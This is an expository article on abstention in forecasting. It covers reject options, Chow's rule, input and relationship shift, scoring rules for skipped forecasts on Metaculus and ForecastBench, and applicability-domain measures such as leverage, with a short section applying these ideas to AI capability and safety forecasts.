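# When to Decline to Forecast: AI Capability Trends and Safety Predictions Outside Their Fitted Conditions

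## What it means for a forecasting method to abstain

A forecasting method is a fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a prediction. Banks use such methods to predict which borrowers will repay, transit agencies to predict passenger numbers, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to predict what the next systems will be able to do. Every method relies on assumptions about how its data arose. When those assumptions fail for a particular case, the method usually still produces a number, which looks like any other. A method abstains when it returns "does not apply" instead of a prediction. Researchers studied this option as early as 1970, mostly for programs that sort things into classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of that work, starts from the fact that machine-learning models otherwise always make a prediction,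 however likely they are to be wrong.

Suppose someone hangs loads of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg from a spring in turn and measures the stretch each time. The readings lie close to a straight line that rises 2 cm per kilogram, with a scatter of about a millimetre. The line gives a stretch of 6 cm for 3 kg and 100 cm for 50 kg, and the calculation is the same for both. But stretch is proportional to load only up to a limit, as the textbook section *Elasticity and Plasticity* explains. Somewhat beyond that limit the spring still recovers when the load comes off, but heavier loads deform it permanently and eventually break it, and a light spring deforms permanently long before 50 kg.

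The forecasting method here is fitting a line and reading off the stretch for a new load. Its *fitted conditions* are the range of cases and the circumstances its data came from, in this case loads of 0 to 5 kg on this one undamaged spring. Its *structural assumption* is the claim about how the data arise that must hold for the output to mean anything. Here, that claim is that stretch stays proportional to load. *Extrapolation* is prediction outside the range of the fitted data, so a forecast for 50 kg is an extrapolation and a forecast for 3 kg is not.

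Whether a forecast extrapolates is a separate question from whether its assumptions hold. If proportionality holds up to 12 kg, the fitted line works at 7 kg, where nobody has measured. Now suppose someone hangs 20 kg on the spring, and it stays 6 cm longer after the weight is removed. A 3 kg load will then pull it to about 12 cm below the original mark instead of 6, although 3 kg is in the middle of the fitted range. If we abstained on every extrapolation, we would discard the good forecast at 7 kg and still make the bad one at 3 kg.

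*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) describes an abstaining method as a pair of functions, *h* and *g*. The user receives *h*'s prediction when *g* returns 1 and no prediction when *g* returns 0. The method's *coverage* is the share of cases in which *g* returns 1. For the spring, a sensible *g* would return 1 only if the load is below the maker's rated limit and the unloaded spring still has its original length. Checking the second condition requires a measurement that the line does not use.

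### Four outputs that look alike

Someone who asks how far the spring will stretch at 50 kg could get any of four answers: "100 cm, give or take 3"; "somewhere between 10 cm and 3 m"; "there is a 50% chance that it exceeds a metre"; or "the line does not apply at this load". The first three are claims about the spring's stretch, whereas the last is about the line, though all four can sound like degrees of caution.

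The confident report comes straight from the standard formula for a prediction interval around a fitted line. The half-width of the interval at a new load $x_0$ is

$$t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where $s$ is the scatter of the readings around the line, $n$ their number, $\bar{x}$ the average load and $t$ a constant that depends on $n$ and the chosen level of confidence. With six readings, a scatter of 0.1 cm and 95% confidence, the half-width is about 0.3 cm at 3 kg and 3.2 cm at 50 kg. So the interval does widen, roughly tenfold. But all of the extra width reflects doubt about the slope of the line. The formula has no term for the possibility that the line stops being a line.

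*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a textbook chapter on predictive modelling, fits a linear model to daily passenger numbers at a Chicago train station from January 2001 to August 2016, leaving out the last two weeks as a test. The model does well on those two weeks. For 15 August 2016, it predicts 20.3, with a 95% interval from 16.2 to 24.5, and the recorded figure is 20.6. For 1 June 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, it predicts 20.1, with an interval from 15.9 to 24.3, but the recorded figure is 0.002. The interval is about as wide as it was four years earlier, so its width would not have warned a user that the prediction was unreliable.

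Widening the interval by hand makes the forecast safer, but it is still a forecast. If the forecaster gives 90% confidence to "between 10 cm and 3 m", about nine in ten such intervals should contain the outcome, and we can check whether they do. The interval also assumes that there will be a stretch to measure, which is false if the spring snaps. An interval from zero to infinity would avoid most of the risk of error, but a reader could not tell from it whether the spring is unpredictable or the line is the wrong way to predict it.

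"50%" causes the most confusion because people use it both to give a probability and to say that they don't know. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, discuss surveys in which surprisingly many respondents put the chance of an event at exactly 50%. Their earlier research suggests that the excess comes from the phrase "fifty-fifty", which many people use to mean that they don't know. But someone who doesn't know the outcome can still be right to answer 50%. In a demonstration in Scientific American's *The problem with failing to admit we don't know*, a speaker asks for the probability of heads before tossing a coin, then again after tossing it and peeking at the result. Most people answer "50–50" both times. The result is already settled when they answer the second time, but 50% is still a good probability because everyone knows how coins behave.

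In the example of the overloaded spring, nobody has that kind of knowledge. Someone who answers "50%" out of ignorance to "will it snap?" may well answer "50%" again to "will it deform without snapping?" and "will it recover completely?" These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but the three answers add up to 150%. Even if the forecaster only meant "I don't know", anyone who bets on the 50% or averages it with other people's forecasts will treat it as a claim that the event is as likely as not.

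"Does not apply" is compatible with the spring stretching 30 cm, stretching 100 cm or breaking. It can still be mistaken, but we would find that out by checking whether the stretch stays proportional to the weight up to 50 kg, not by measuring where the weight ends up. If the spring deformed and happened to stretch exactly 100 cm, the abstention would still have been right.

In *Abstaining machine learning*, the philosopher Daniela Schuster (2025) distinguishes "attached" from "merged" abstaining systems. An attached system has a separate component that accepts or rejects cases, either before or after the predictor runs. If the user asks which breed a dog is, abstention depends on a second question, whether the answer to the first is certain enough. In a merged system, abstention is one more possible answer to the original question. During training, such a system might incur a penalty of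 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, so it learns to abstain wherever it would otherwise be wrong more than one time in five. Schuster prefers merged systems because they are closer to human suspension of judgement. But the attached design seems more useful for forecasts from a short series. Six readings of a spring are far too few for a system to learn when to abstain, and a separate check lets the reader see which assumption failed.

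### Ambiguity and novelty

There are two different reasons to withhold a prediction, and Schuster illustrates both with a program that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. The program may receive a photograph of a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat of another breed. Both breeds are in its training data, but it cannot tell which one is correct. Withholding an answer when the method is applicable but cannot tell the possible outcomes apart is called *ambiguity rejection*. Chow's rule, the classic rule of this type, withholds an answer when even the most likely one is not likely enough. The program may instead receive a picture of a cat, in which case any breed it names will be wrong. Withholding an answer because the case is unlike those the method was fitted on is called *novelty rejection*.

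An input can be novel even when the right answer is on the list. In another of Schuster's examples, the training photographs were all taken in summer and the new one shows a dog standing in snow. The breed may be on the list, but the program has little basis for picking it.

Ambiguity rejections and novelty rejections call for different remedies. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* gives the example of a test result that puts the chance of a COVID-19 infection at 51%. The natural response is to take another measurement on the same patient. The breed program needs different training data or a different program, because another photograph of the cat would not help. After an ambiguity rejection, a forecaster can fairly tell the user that the outcomes are close to evenly balanced, which is information about the case. That balance is not worth reporting after a novelty rejection, because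 it came from a method that does not apply.

A method's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a case falls outside its fitted conditions. The line through the spring readings looks more precise at 50 kg, where the margin of error is about 3% of the predicted stretch, than at 3 kg, where it is about 5%.

### When the cases change and when the relationship changes

A method can leave its fitted conditions through input shift or relationship shift. In *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, the new cases differ from the fitted ones, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. In the notation of *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), $P_A(X) \neq P_B(X)$ but $P_A(Y \mid X) = P_B(Y \mid X)$, where A is the old conditions, B the new conditions, X the inputs and Y the outcome. In *relationship shift*, or concept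 shift, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes: $P_A(Y \mid X) \neq P_B(Y \mid X)$.

*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) illustrates both kinds of shift with examples from lending. Its example of input shift is a growing economy in which wages rise, so that a lender's old model is applied to incomes that were rare in its training data. Its example of relationship shift is a change in loan interest rates, after which the same person may carry a different risk. The wage example is pure input shift only if a given income still implies the same chance of repayment, which it probably does not if prices have risen along with wages.

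Input shift can cause errors even when the underlying relation stays the same, because a method learns the relation only where it has data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct labels are the same, but little of what the program learned about fur and lighting applies to cartoons. In the spring example, the line still predicts correctly at 7 kg, which is an input shift, but fails for the 3 kg load on the stretched-out spring, which is a relationship shift.

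The most important difference between the two kinds of shift, for abstention, is when they can be detected. Input shift can be detected from the inputs before any outcome is known; Schuster notes that detecting an outlier typically requires no information about the correct answers. Relationship shift may leave the inputs looking ordinary. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type of shift for any method that learns from data, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship, and the only remedy is further learning from new cases with known outcomes. In forecasting, those outcomes lie in the future, so a forecaster who wants to catch a relationship shift in time has to look for it in other ways, such as checking the length of the unloaded spring.

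Real failures often combine a change in the relation between inputs and outcome with inputs unlike the training data. By June 2020, the relation between the day of the week and the number of passengers in Chicago had plainly changed. But the model also used earlier passenger numbers at twenty stations as inputs, and these were far outside nearly all the training data. A check on the inputs alone would have caught the problem in this case, but such a check isn't reliable in general.

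### The method abstains, the forecaster need not

When a method abstains, the forecaster can still make a fallback forecast by some other means, though it will be broader and usually less precise. If the line does not apply at 50 kg, the person holding the weight can look up the grade of steel, ask the manufacturer, or hang 50 kg on a spare spring. Anyone in Chicago in June 2020 who had walked past the station could have predicted a nearly empty platform, and would have beaten the model by a wide margin. Lenders et al. describe abstaining programs as passing the cases they reject to better models or human experts.

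A method's abstention is useful even though a careful forecaster could instead treat doubt about the straight line as more uncertainty and widen the interval. That approach has some merit as advice to a person, but the six readings do not show how wide the interval should be. A person who widens "100 cm, give or take 3" to "between 10 cm and 3 m" is drawing on knowledge of metals or memories of broken springs, and has switched to another method. This is often sensible, but presenting the result as the fitted line's prediction is misleading because it implies that the measurements support the wide interval, when they have no bearing on it. It is also a mistake to take the line's failure as proof that nobody can know anything about heavy loads.

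### Three kinds of AI forecast

The same distinctions apply to three kinds of forecast about AI. The first extends a trend in measured capability. Researchers test successive AI systems, plot the scores against release dates and extend the curve. A prominent example is the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

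A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small models and use it to predict how a much larger one will perform.

The third kind is a prediction of safe behaviour from tests. Evaluators watch what a system does in a limited set of trial situations and infer what it will do once many people use it for their own purposes.

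People use capability trends, scaling laws and safety tests mainly outside their data, because that is where they are useful. Trends are of interest for next year's systems, which lie beyond the last data point. A scaling law saves money only if it predicts the performance of a model that nobody has yet paid to train. Evaluators run safety tests to learn about harm before it happens, so they test in settings where a mistake does less damage than it would in real use. A rule against extrapolating would therefore rule out all three kinds of forecast. The practical task is to separate extrapolations that are still reliable, like the 7 kg load on the spring, from those that are not, like the 50 kg load, and to notice when someone has already overstretched the spring.

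## Rules for withholding a prediction and ways to score them

C. K. Chow derived the classic rule for abstaining in 1970 by comparing the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of giving no answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $d$. If the most probable answer has probability $p_{\max}$, giving it costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

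$$1 - p_{\max} > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_{\max} < 1 - d$$

With $d = 0.2$, the method should abstain whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.8. Suppose the most likely breed has a probability of 70% for each of 100 photographs of dogs. Naming that breed every time produces about 30 errors and a total penalty of about 30, while abstaining every time gives a penalty of 20. At 90%, the penalty for errors is only about 10, so the method should answer. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the method should never abstain when the penalty for abstaining is 0.5 or more.

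The rule needs a value for $d$, and Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, warn that this value depends heavily on context. For a doctor, it might be the price of another test. For a forecaster, it's roughly the expected error of the fallback forecast plus the effort of making it, so a good fallback lowers the penalty for abstaining.

A forecast such as "a 70% chance of rain" is neither right nor wrong, and Chow's costs don't fit it directly. Forecasters often grade such statements with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

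$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

With a penalty of 0.16 for abstaining, the forecaster should abstain when the expected score, $p(1-p)$, exceeds 0.16, which happens when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The forecaster therefore withholds a 70% forecast, which has an expected score of 0.21, and publishes a 90% forecast, which has an expected score of 0.09. Since $p(1-p)$ is never above 0.25, a penalty of 0.25 or more again means always answering.

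This rule is odd for people who want probabilities, because it withholds a correct 50% forecast for a coin toss. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) discuss a program that estimates from a scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer. A patient's true risk may be 30%, which could change their treatment, but a program that answers only when the outcome is clear would withhold that figure. They therefore train the selection function to reject cases where the stated probability is itself unreliable. Among the accepted patients to whom the program gives a 30% risk, about 30% should then develop cancer. In their tests on images and lung scans, this reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18–25% compared with simpler rules based on confidence. They trained the selector on artificially altered copies of the data to prepare it for unfamiliar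 cases, but they say it isn't guaranteed to work on other kinds of change.

### Coverage and selective risk

A method that abstains more has lower coverage, and if it abstains on the right cases it makes fewer errors on the rest. The pair of functions $h$ (which predicts) and $g$ (which accepts or rejects) is called a *selective predictor*. Its *selective risk* is the average loss on the cases it answers:

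$$R(h,g) = \frac{E[\ell(h(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one case, $E$ is the average over all cases, and the denominator is the coverage. Suppose we apply a method to 100 cases. It has a 2% chance of error on each of 50 cases, a 10% chance on each of 30, and a 40% chance on each of the other 20.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost if $d = 0.2$ |
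|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 12 | 12% | 12 |
| All but the hardest 20 | 80% | 4 | 5% | 8 |
| Only the easiest 50 | 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 |

Answering only the easiest 50 gives the lowest selective risk, but total loss is lowest at 80% coverage. Selective risk alone is thus a poor basis for comparing methods, since a method can achieve a very low one by answering only one easy case in a thousand.

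Often nobody can name a value for $d$. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two substitutes. The user can set a ceiling on selective risk and answer as many cases as it allows, or set a minimum coverage and answer the cases with the lowest expected loss. In the table, a 5% ceiling on selective risk gives 80% coverage. Both approaches lead to much the same policy as Chow's, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and answer those below a cutoff. Developers usually choose the cutoff using data they held back from training, because a method's confidence on its training data can be misleading.

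All of this assumes that the ranking is roughly right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a single-author company preprint, states that raising the confidence threshold never reduces accuracy exactly when, for every threshold, the cases in any band just below it are no more accurate on average than the cases above it. Doku checked this on film ratings, using later ratings as the test set. When confidence depended on the number of past ratings, accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, which was no better than abstaining at random. Measures based on recency or on disagreement among several models reduced this to one or two steps. A plausible explanation is that even a thousand old ratings are weak evidence about tastes that have since changed, though the test covers only one dataset and a handful of steps.

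### Why confidence thresholds fail on novel cases

Suppose a program tells a small breed of dog from a large one by shoulder height, and all its training dogs stood between 40 and 60 cm. It uses a logistic curve, a standard choice for two-way classification, and the fitted probability of the large breed at height $x$ is

$$P(\text{large}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-50)/3}}$$

The formula gives 66% for a dog of 52 cm and 93% for one of 58 cm. With $d = 0.2$, Chow's rule withholds a prediction for the shorter dog and allows one for the taller dog, which is reasonable. For a horse of 160 cm, the formula gives a probability that differs from 1 by about one part in ten quadrillion, so the program classifies the horse as a large dog, with a higher probability than it gives any dog in its training data.

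The arithmetic is correct. The formula gives the probability of the large breed assuming that the animal belongs to one of the two breeds, and under that assumption greater height is always stronger evidence for the large one. Chow proved his rule optimal for the case where the true probabilities are known. Comparing $1 - p_{\max}$ with $d$ is still correct when the horse arrives, but the program has no usable value for $p_{\max}$ because the horse belongs to neither breed.

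The Brier version fails in the same way. If a method gives a forecast 99% probability on a novel case, the expected score based on that probability is about 0.01, low enough to pass almost any threshold. If such forecasts come true only half the time, the actual expected score is 0.49. Fisch and colleagues note that even models with reliable probabilities on familiar data can become badly miscalibrated when the data change.

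Novelty rejection therefore needs a selection function based on the case itself. In one medical example that Ruggieri and Pugnana cite, a program withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data, even when the predictor's confidence is high. A cautious design runs such a check first and applies Chow's rule only to the cases that pass. Measuring the distance between a case and the training data is a separate problem.

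### Abstention in time-series forecasting

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty*, built a forecaster with two checks. A neural network compresses each new stretch of data into a few numbers, and the system rejects the stretch if those numbers are far from the ones for the training data. Otherwise, the system estimates how variable the forecast error will be and rejects the forecast if that estimate is too high.

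They added these checks to three existing forecasting models and tested them on five datasets of transformer readings, weather and exchange rates, tuning the thresholds to reject 10% of cases. For one model on one of the transformer datasets, at the shortest forecast length, the mean absolute error was 0.169 without rejection. On the forecasts that were kept, it was 0.159 with the novelty check alone, 0.154 with the ambiguity check alone and 0.144 with both. It's hard to say how much each check contributed, because rejecting more cases tends to lower the error and the comparison doesn't include the share that each version rejected.

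The benefit also varied widely between datasets. Assuming the underlying forecasts stayed the same, an overall error of 0.169 and an error of 0.144 on the 90% kept imply an error of about 0.39 on the rejected 10%, so those forecasts were clearly worth avoiding. On exchange rates, the same calculation gives about 0.10 for the rejected forecasts and 0.085 for the rest. If the penalty for abstaining there is more than 0.10 in the same units, the system would do better to answer every case. The main results leave this penalty out, although the paper's formula for risk includes it.

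A second model can also decide when to abstain by learning where the first one tends to fail. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how large a forecast's error would be relative to other errors on the same series, using features of the most recent observations such as trend and complexity. The model expresses the error as a percentile, so what it learns from one collection of series can carry over to another with different units. It doesn't need the forecast itself, so it can screen cases in advance.

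They tested it with two neural forecasters on standard collections of monthly and quarterly series. They trained the second forecaster on one collection, then adjusted it somewhat to another before applying it there. The table gives one forecaster's average percentage-type error on monthly tourism series, counting only the forecasts it kept. With nothing rejected, the error was 0.288.

| Basis for rejection | 10% rejected | 20% rejected | 40% rejected |
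|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
| Spread of recent errors | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.228 |
| Width of prediction interval | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

Rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals increased the average error because those forecasts were more accurate than the rest. With 40% rejected, the figures imply an error of about 0.23 on the rejected forecasts and 0.325 on those kept. A wide interval therefore doesn't guarantee a large error, although rejecting by interval width helped slightly on some of the other collections. Using the simple spread of recent errors worked nearly as well here as using the second model, but it fell further behind on some quarterly series.

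The percentile design identifies the worst tenth of forecasts for each series, but it doesn't show whether those forecasts are bad or the rest are useful. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates relative risk, not calibrated probabilities. The method also did worse when they applied it to a new collection without adjustment, and they warn that it becomes less reliable if the training series don't represent the new ones.

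Many forecasts cover several future dates, and a method may be usable for only some of them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting*, compare three ways to abstain. Full abstention withholds the whole forecast, for instance when a badly attached sensor has spoiled the input. Partial abstention forecasts only the early dates, for instance when an athlete's next few seasons are easier to predict than the end of their career. Interval abstention can also skip early dates, which is useful after a road accident, when the delay in the next few minutes may be harder to predict than traffic an hour later.

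For partial abstention, a calculation close to Chow's gives the best stopping point. The forecaster adds up the expected errors over the dates covered and subtracts a fixed reward, $\gamma$, for each date. Suppose the expected errors on five successive dates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and $\gamma$ is 0.4. The totals for stopping after one, two, three, four and five dates are then −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1. The total is lowest at three dates, so the forecaster predicts the first three and abstains on the rest. The reward serves the same purpose as Chow's penalty for abstaining, and is set to reach a target level of coverage.

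They tested all three versions on 24 public datasets, with targets between 70% and 95% coverage. Their full-abstention method had lower selective risk than three alternatives on 22 of the datasets, with average reductions of 14% to 19%. Partial abstention lowered the risk by a further 7%, and interval abstention by another 2%. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval usually starts at the first date.

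Stradiotti and colleagues assume that new series are similar enough to the old ones to be interchangeable with them, a condition that matters a good deal outside the laboratory, and they leave novelty rejection to future work. All three papers tune their thresholds to reject or keep a chosen share of cases from a large pool, which a forecaster with one short series doesn't have. If a structural break has made the method useless for every new case, the right coverage is zero, and a forecaster can't learn this from a quota chosen on past data.

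### When answering fewer questions improves the score

The scoring method determines whether a forecaster benefits from abstaining. Suppose forecaster A answers 100 questions with a mean Brier score of 0.15, while forecaster B answers only the 40 easiest and scores 0.08. Ranking them by average score puts B first. But A scored 0.05 on those same 40 questions, so B did worse on the only questions where the two can be compared.

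The other 60 questions worsen A's average. A's total over all 100 questions is 15. The easy 40 contributed 2 of that and the other 60 contributed 13, or about 0.22 each, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Comparing A and B only on shared questions removes B's unfair advantage, but it ignores whether B was right to skip the rest. Adding a penalty for each skipped question takes this into account. If the penalty is 0.25, B's average over the 100 questions is 0.182 and A wins. If it is 0.16, B's average is 0.128 and B wins, even though B's forecasts were worse on average on the shared questions. The ranking switches at a penalty of about 0.197.

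So B's abstentions help users who have a fallback that scores better than 0.197 on the hard questions, but not those who would have to guess. A would have done better still by answering only the 40 easy questions, with an average of 0.116 at the lower penalty for abstaining. The contest organizer has to set the same penalty for everyone before the outcomes are known. Otherwise forecasters can choose their questions to suit the score.

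### Missing forecasts on Metaculus and ForecastBench

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ranks people in its tournaments by the weighted sum of their Peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. A skipped question adds 0 to the sum. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, each forecast gets a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between that log score and those of the other forecasters.

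Skipping a question therefore scores the same as forecasting it as well as the others did on average. B's strategy fails under this rule because easy questions are easy for everyone, and a forecaster who does worse than the others on them gets a negative score. Prizes also favour people who answer a lot of questions, because each person's share is proportional to the square of their summed score. If two people both average +10 per question, one who answers 100 questions receives 6.25 times as much money as one who answers 40.

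Suppose the other forecasters extend a trend and give it a 95% chance of continuing, but one participant notices that their method no longer applies. If she skips the question, she scores 0. If she enters 50% instead, she scores about −64 when the trend continues and +230 when it doesn't. If 50% is the right probability, her expected score is about +83. Metaculus therefore rewards her for entering a better forecast, but not for rejecting the method.

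Skipping a question protects someone who expects to do worse than the other participants, for example because they lack information that everyone else has. But if everyone is using the same method and it doesn't apply, a person who notices the problem loses by skipping.

Before March 2024, Metaculus penalized missing forecasts directly. It multiplied the exponential of each forecaster's total score by their coverage, which also depended on how early they had entered their forecasts, and divided prizes in proportion to the result. Someone who answered half the questions from the first day had a coverage of 50%, which halved their result whatever their reason for skipping the others. The present rule penalizes abstention less, although its squared prize formula still gives people an incentive to answer.

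ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems and people, is stricter about missing forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard and that ForecastBench fills any missing forecast with 50%. B, with 40% coverage, would not appear.

The 50% fill treats a blank as a forecast of 50%, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25. This is the highest expected score that an honest and well-calibrated forecast can have, so a forecaster who makes such forecasts can't expect to gain by abstaining, but an overconfident one can. A system that assigns 95% and is right only half the time has an expected score of 0.45, so leaving the question blank would lower its expected score by 0.20. Entering 50% would lower it by the same amount, so the score doesn't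 distinguish abstaining from forecasting even odds.

ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. On questions from prediction markets, where traders' bets produce a price that works as a probability, the main leaderboard subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market price $q$ is well calibrated, a blank answer does worse than the market by an expected

$$0.25 - q(1-q) = (q - 0.5)^2$$

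A blank carries no penalty relative to the market when the price is 50%, and a penalty of about 0.20 when it's 95%. The penalty grows as the price moves away from 50% in either direction. This scoring suits ambiguous questions better than novel ones, because a case can lie far outside a model's fitted conditions while well-informed traders have little doubt about it. The model is then heavily penalized for a fully justified abstention.

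The fill and the coverage requirement are strict so that a system can't climb the table by skipping questions the market has nearly settled. Dominus found that the average forecaster compares best with the market on questions priced near 50%, by a margin of 0.035 over the questions with the most extreme prices. That is about twice the 0.017 by which superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, beat the market in the benchmark's data.

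Those rules can't remove every difference in which forecasters answered which questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and newer AI systems have answered others, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its objection is sound in principle, but Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix of market prices would change the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

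The market questions also come with an excellent fallback, the market price. Entrants on the main leaderboard can see the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than that price. ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, defined by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as $(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100\%$. Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. By Dominus's calculation for August 2026, copying the price onto every market question would have scored about 71. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they couldn't see the price and 68.1 when they could. Most entrants would have done best on these questions by always submitting the price instead of their own method's forecast, whereas leaving the answers blank would have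 scored only 50.

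## Measuring how far a case lies from the fitted data

Chemists had to decide earlier than most forecasters how far a case can lie from the fitted data before a model shouldn't be used, because regulators wanted to rely on their predictions. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from features of its molecular structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for using these models in regulation. One requires a defined domain of applicability. The other four ask for a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, appropriate measures of fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible.

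The *applicability domain* is the set of cases for which the developer vouches for a method's predictions. The simplest way to declare one is to list the range of each input in the fitted data and reject any chemical outside those ranges, but this misses unusual combinations of inputs. If the small molecules in the data all dissolve easily in water and the large ones don't, a large molecule that dissolves easily is within both ranges, although the data contain nothing like it. A useful measure of distance therefore has to take the inputs together.

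### Leverage

For a linear model, the usual measure is leverage:

$$h_0 = x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0$$

$X$ is the table of fitted data, with a row for each case and a column for each coefficient (the constant gets a column of ones), and $x_0$ is the corresponding row for the new case. For a straight line with one input, this reduces to

$$h_0 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

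These terms follow the 1 under the square root in the spring's prediction interval. The average leverage of the fitted cases is $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients, and the usual warning level is $3p/n$.

Take a straight-line trend through ten points at x = 1 to 10. The line has two coefficients, so the warning level is 0.6.

| New case at x = | Leverage | Above 0.6? | Interval width compared with x = 10 |
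|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | No | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.47 | No | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.61 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.65 | Yes | 1.6 |

Leverage at 20 is more than four times the warning level, yet the prediction interval is only about 1.6 times as wide as at 10. The width is proportional to the square root of 1 plus the leverage and, as with the spring, doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship stops being linear. A reader who looks only at the interval will see a modest loss of precision, even though a chemist would withhold the prediction.

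The warning level is a convention and doesn't mark a change in the process behind the data. Rearranging the formula shows that, for any straight-line fit, leverage passes $3p/n$ at $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, standard deviations from the average input, which is x = 11.9 in the example. Some analysts use $2p/n$ instead, which lowers the limit to about 10.5 and rules out x = 11 as well.

In the earlier spring example, this rule leads to two mistakes. With six readings at 0 to 5 kg, the warning level is 1. The 7 kg load has a leverage of 1.32, so the rule rules out a forecast, although the line is still accurate there. The 3 kg load on the overstretched spring has a leverage of 0.18, so the rule allows one, and it is wrong by 6 cm.

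Models with many correlated inputs need a little more preparation. For the Chicago train station, *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* uses principal component analysis, which replaces correlated columns of data with fewer, uncorrelated ones. Nine of these capture 99% of the variation in passenger numbers at twenty stations. The chapter then measures each day's distance from the centre of the training data and reports the share of training days that lie closer, instead of setting a fixed limit. Half the training days are within 3.7 of the centre. The first test day, 15 August 2016, is at 4.88, farther out than 67% of training days. The distance for 1 June 2020 is 9.39, farther out than 99.8%, so only about a dozen of the 5,684 training days were as unusual.

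### Distance to the nearest fitted case

Measures based on the centre of the data can't detect a gap in the middle. Suppose the ten points are at 1 to 5 and at 16 to 20. Leverage is lowest at 10.5, in the middle of the gap, even though the nearest point is 5.5 units away.

Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed an alternative for maps in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020). An ecologist might measure soil at a few hundred sites and use climate and satellite data to predict it everywhere else, including mountains and deserts that nobody sampled. Meyer and Pebesma's method puts all the inputs on a common scale and weights each by its importance in the model, so that differences in inputs the model doesn't use don't count. For each new location, it finds the most similar training site and measures the distance between the two. Dividing that distance by the average distance between training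 sites gives the *dissimilarity index*.

To set a cutoff, the method computes the same index for every training site, but looks for the nearest neighbour only among sites in other cross-validation groups. (In cross-validation, the modeller repeatedly leaves out one group, fits the model to the rest and measures the error on the group left out.) The cutoff is the 75th percentile of these training values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing such maps. Locations with an index at or below the cutoff form the *area of applicability*, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes as the area where the modeller assumes that the cross-validated error holds.

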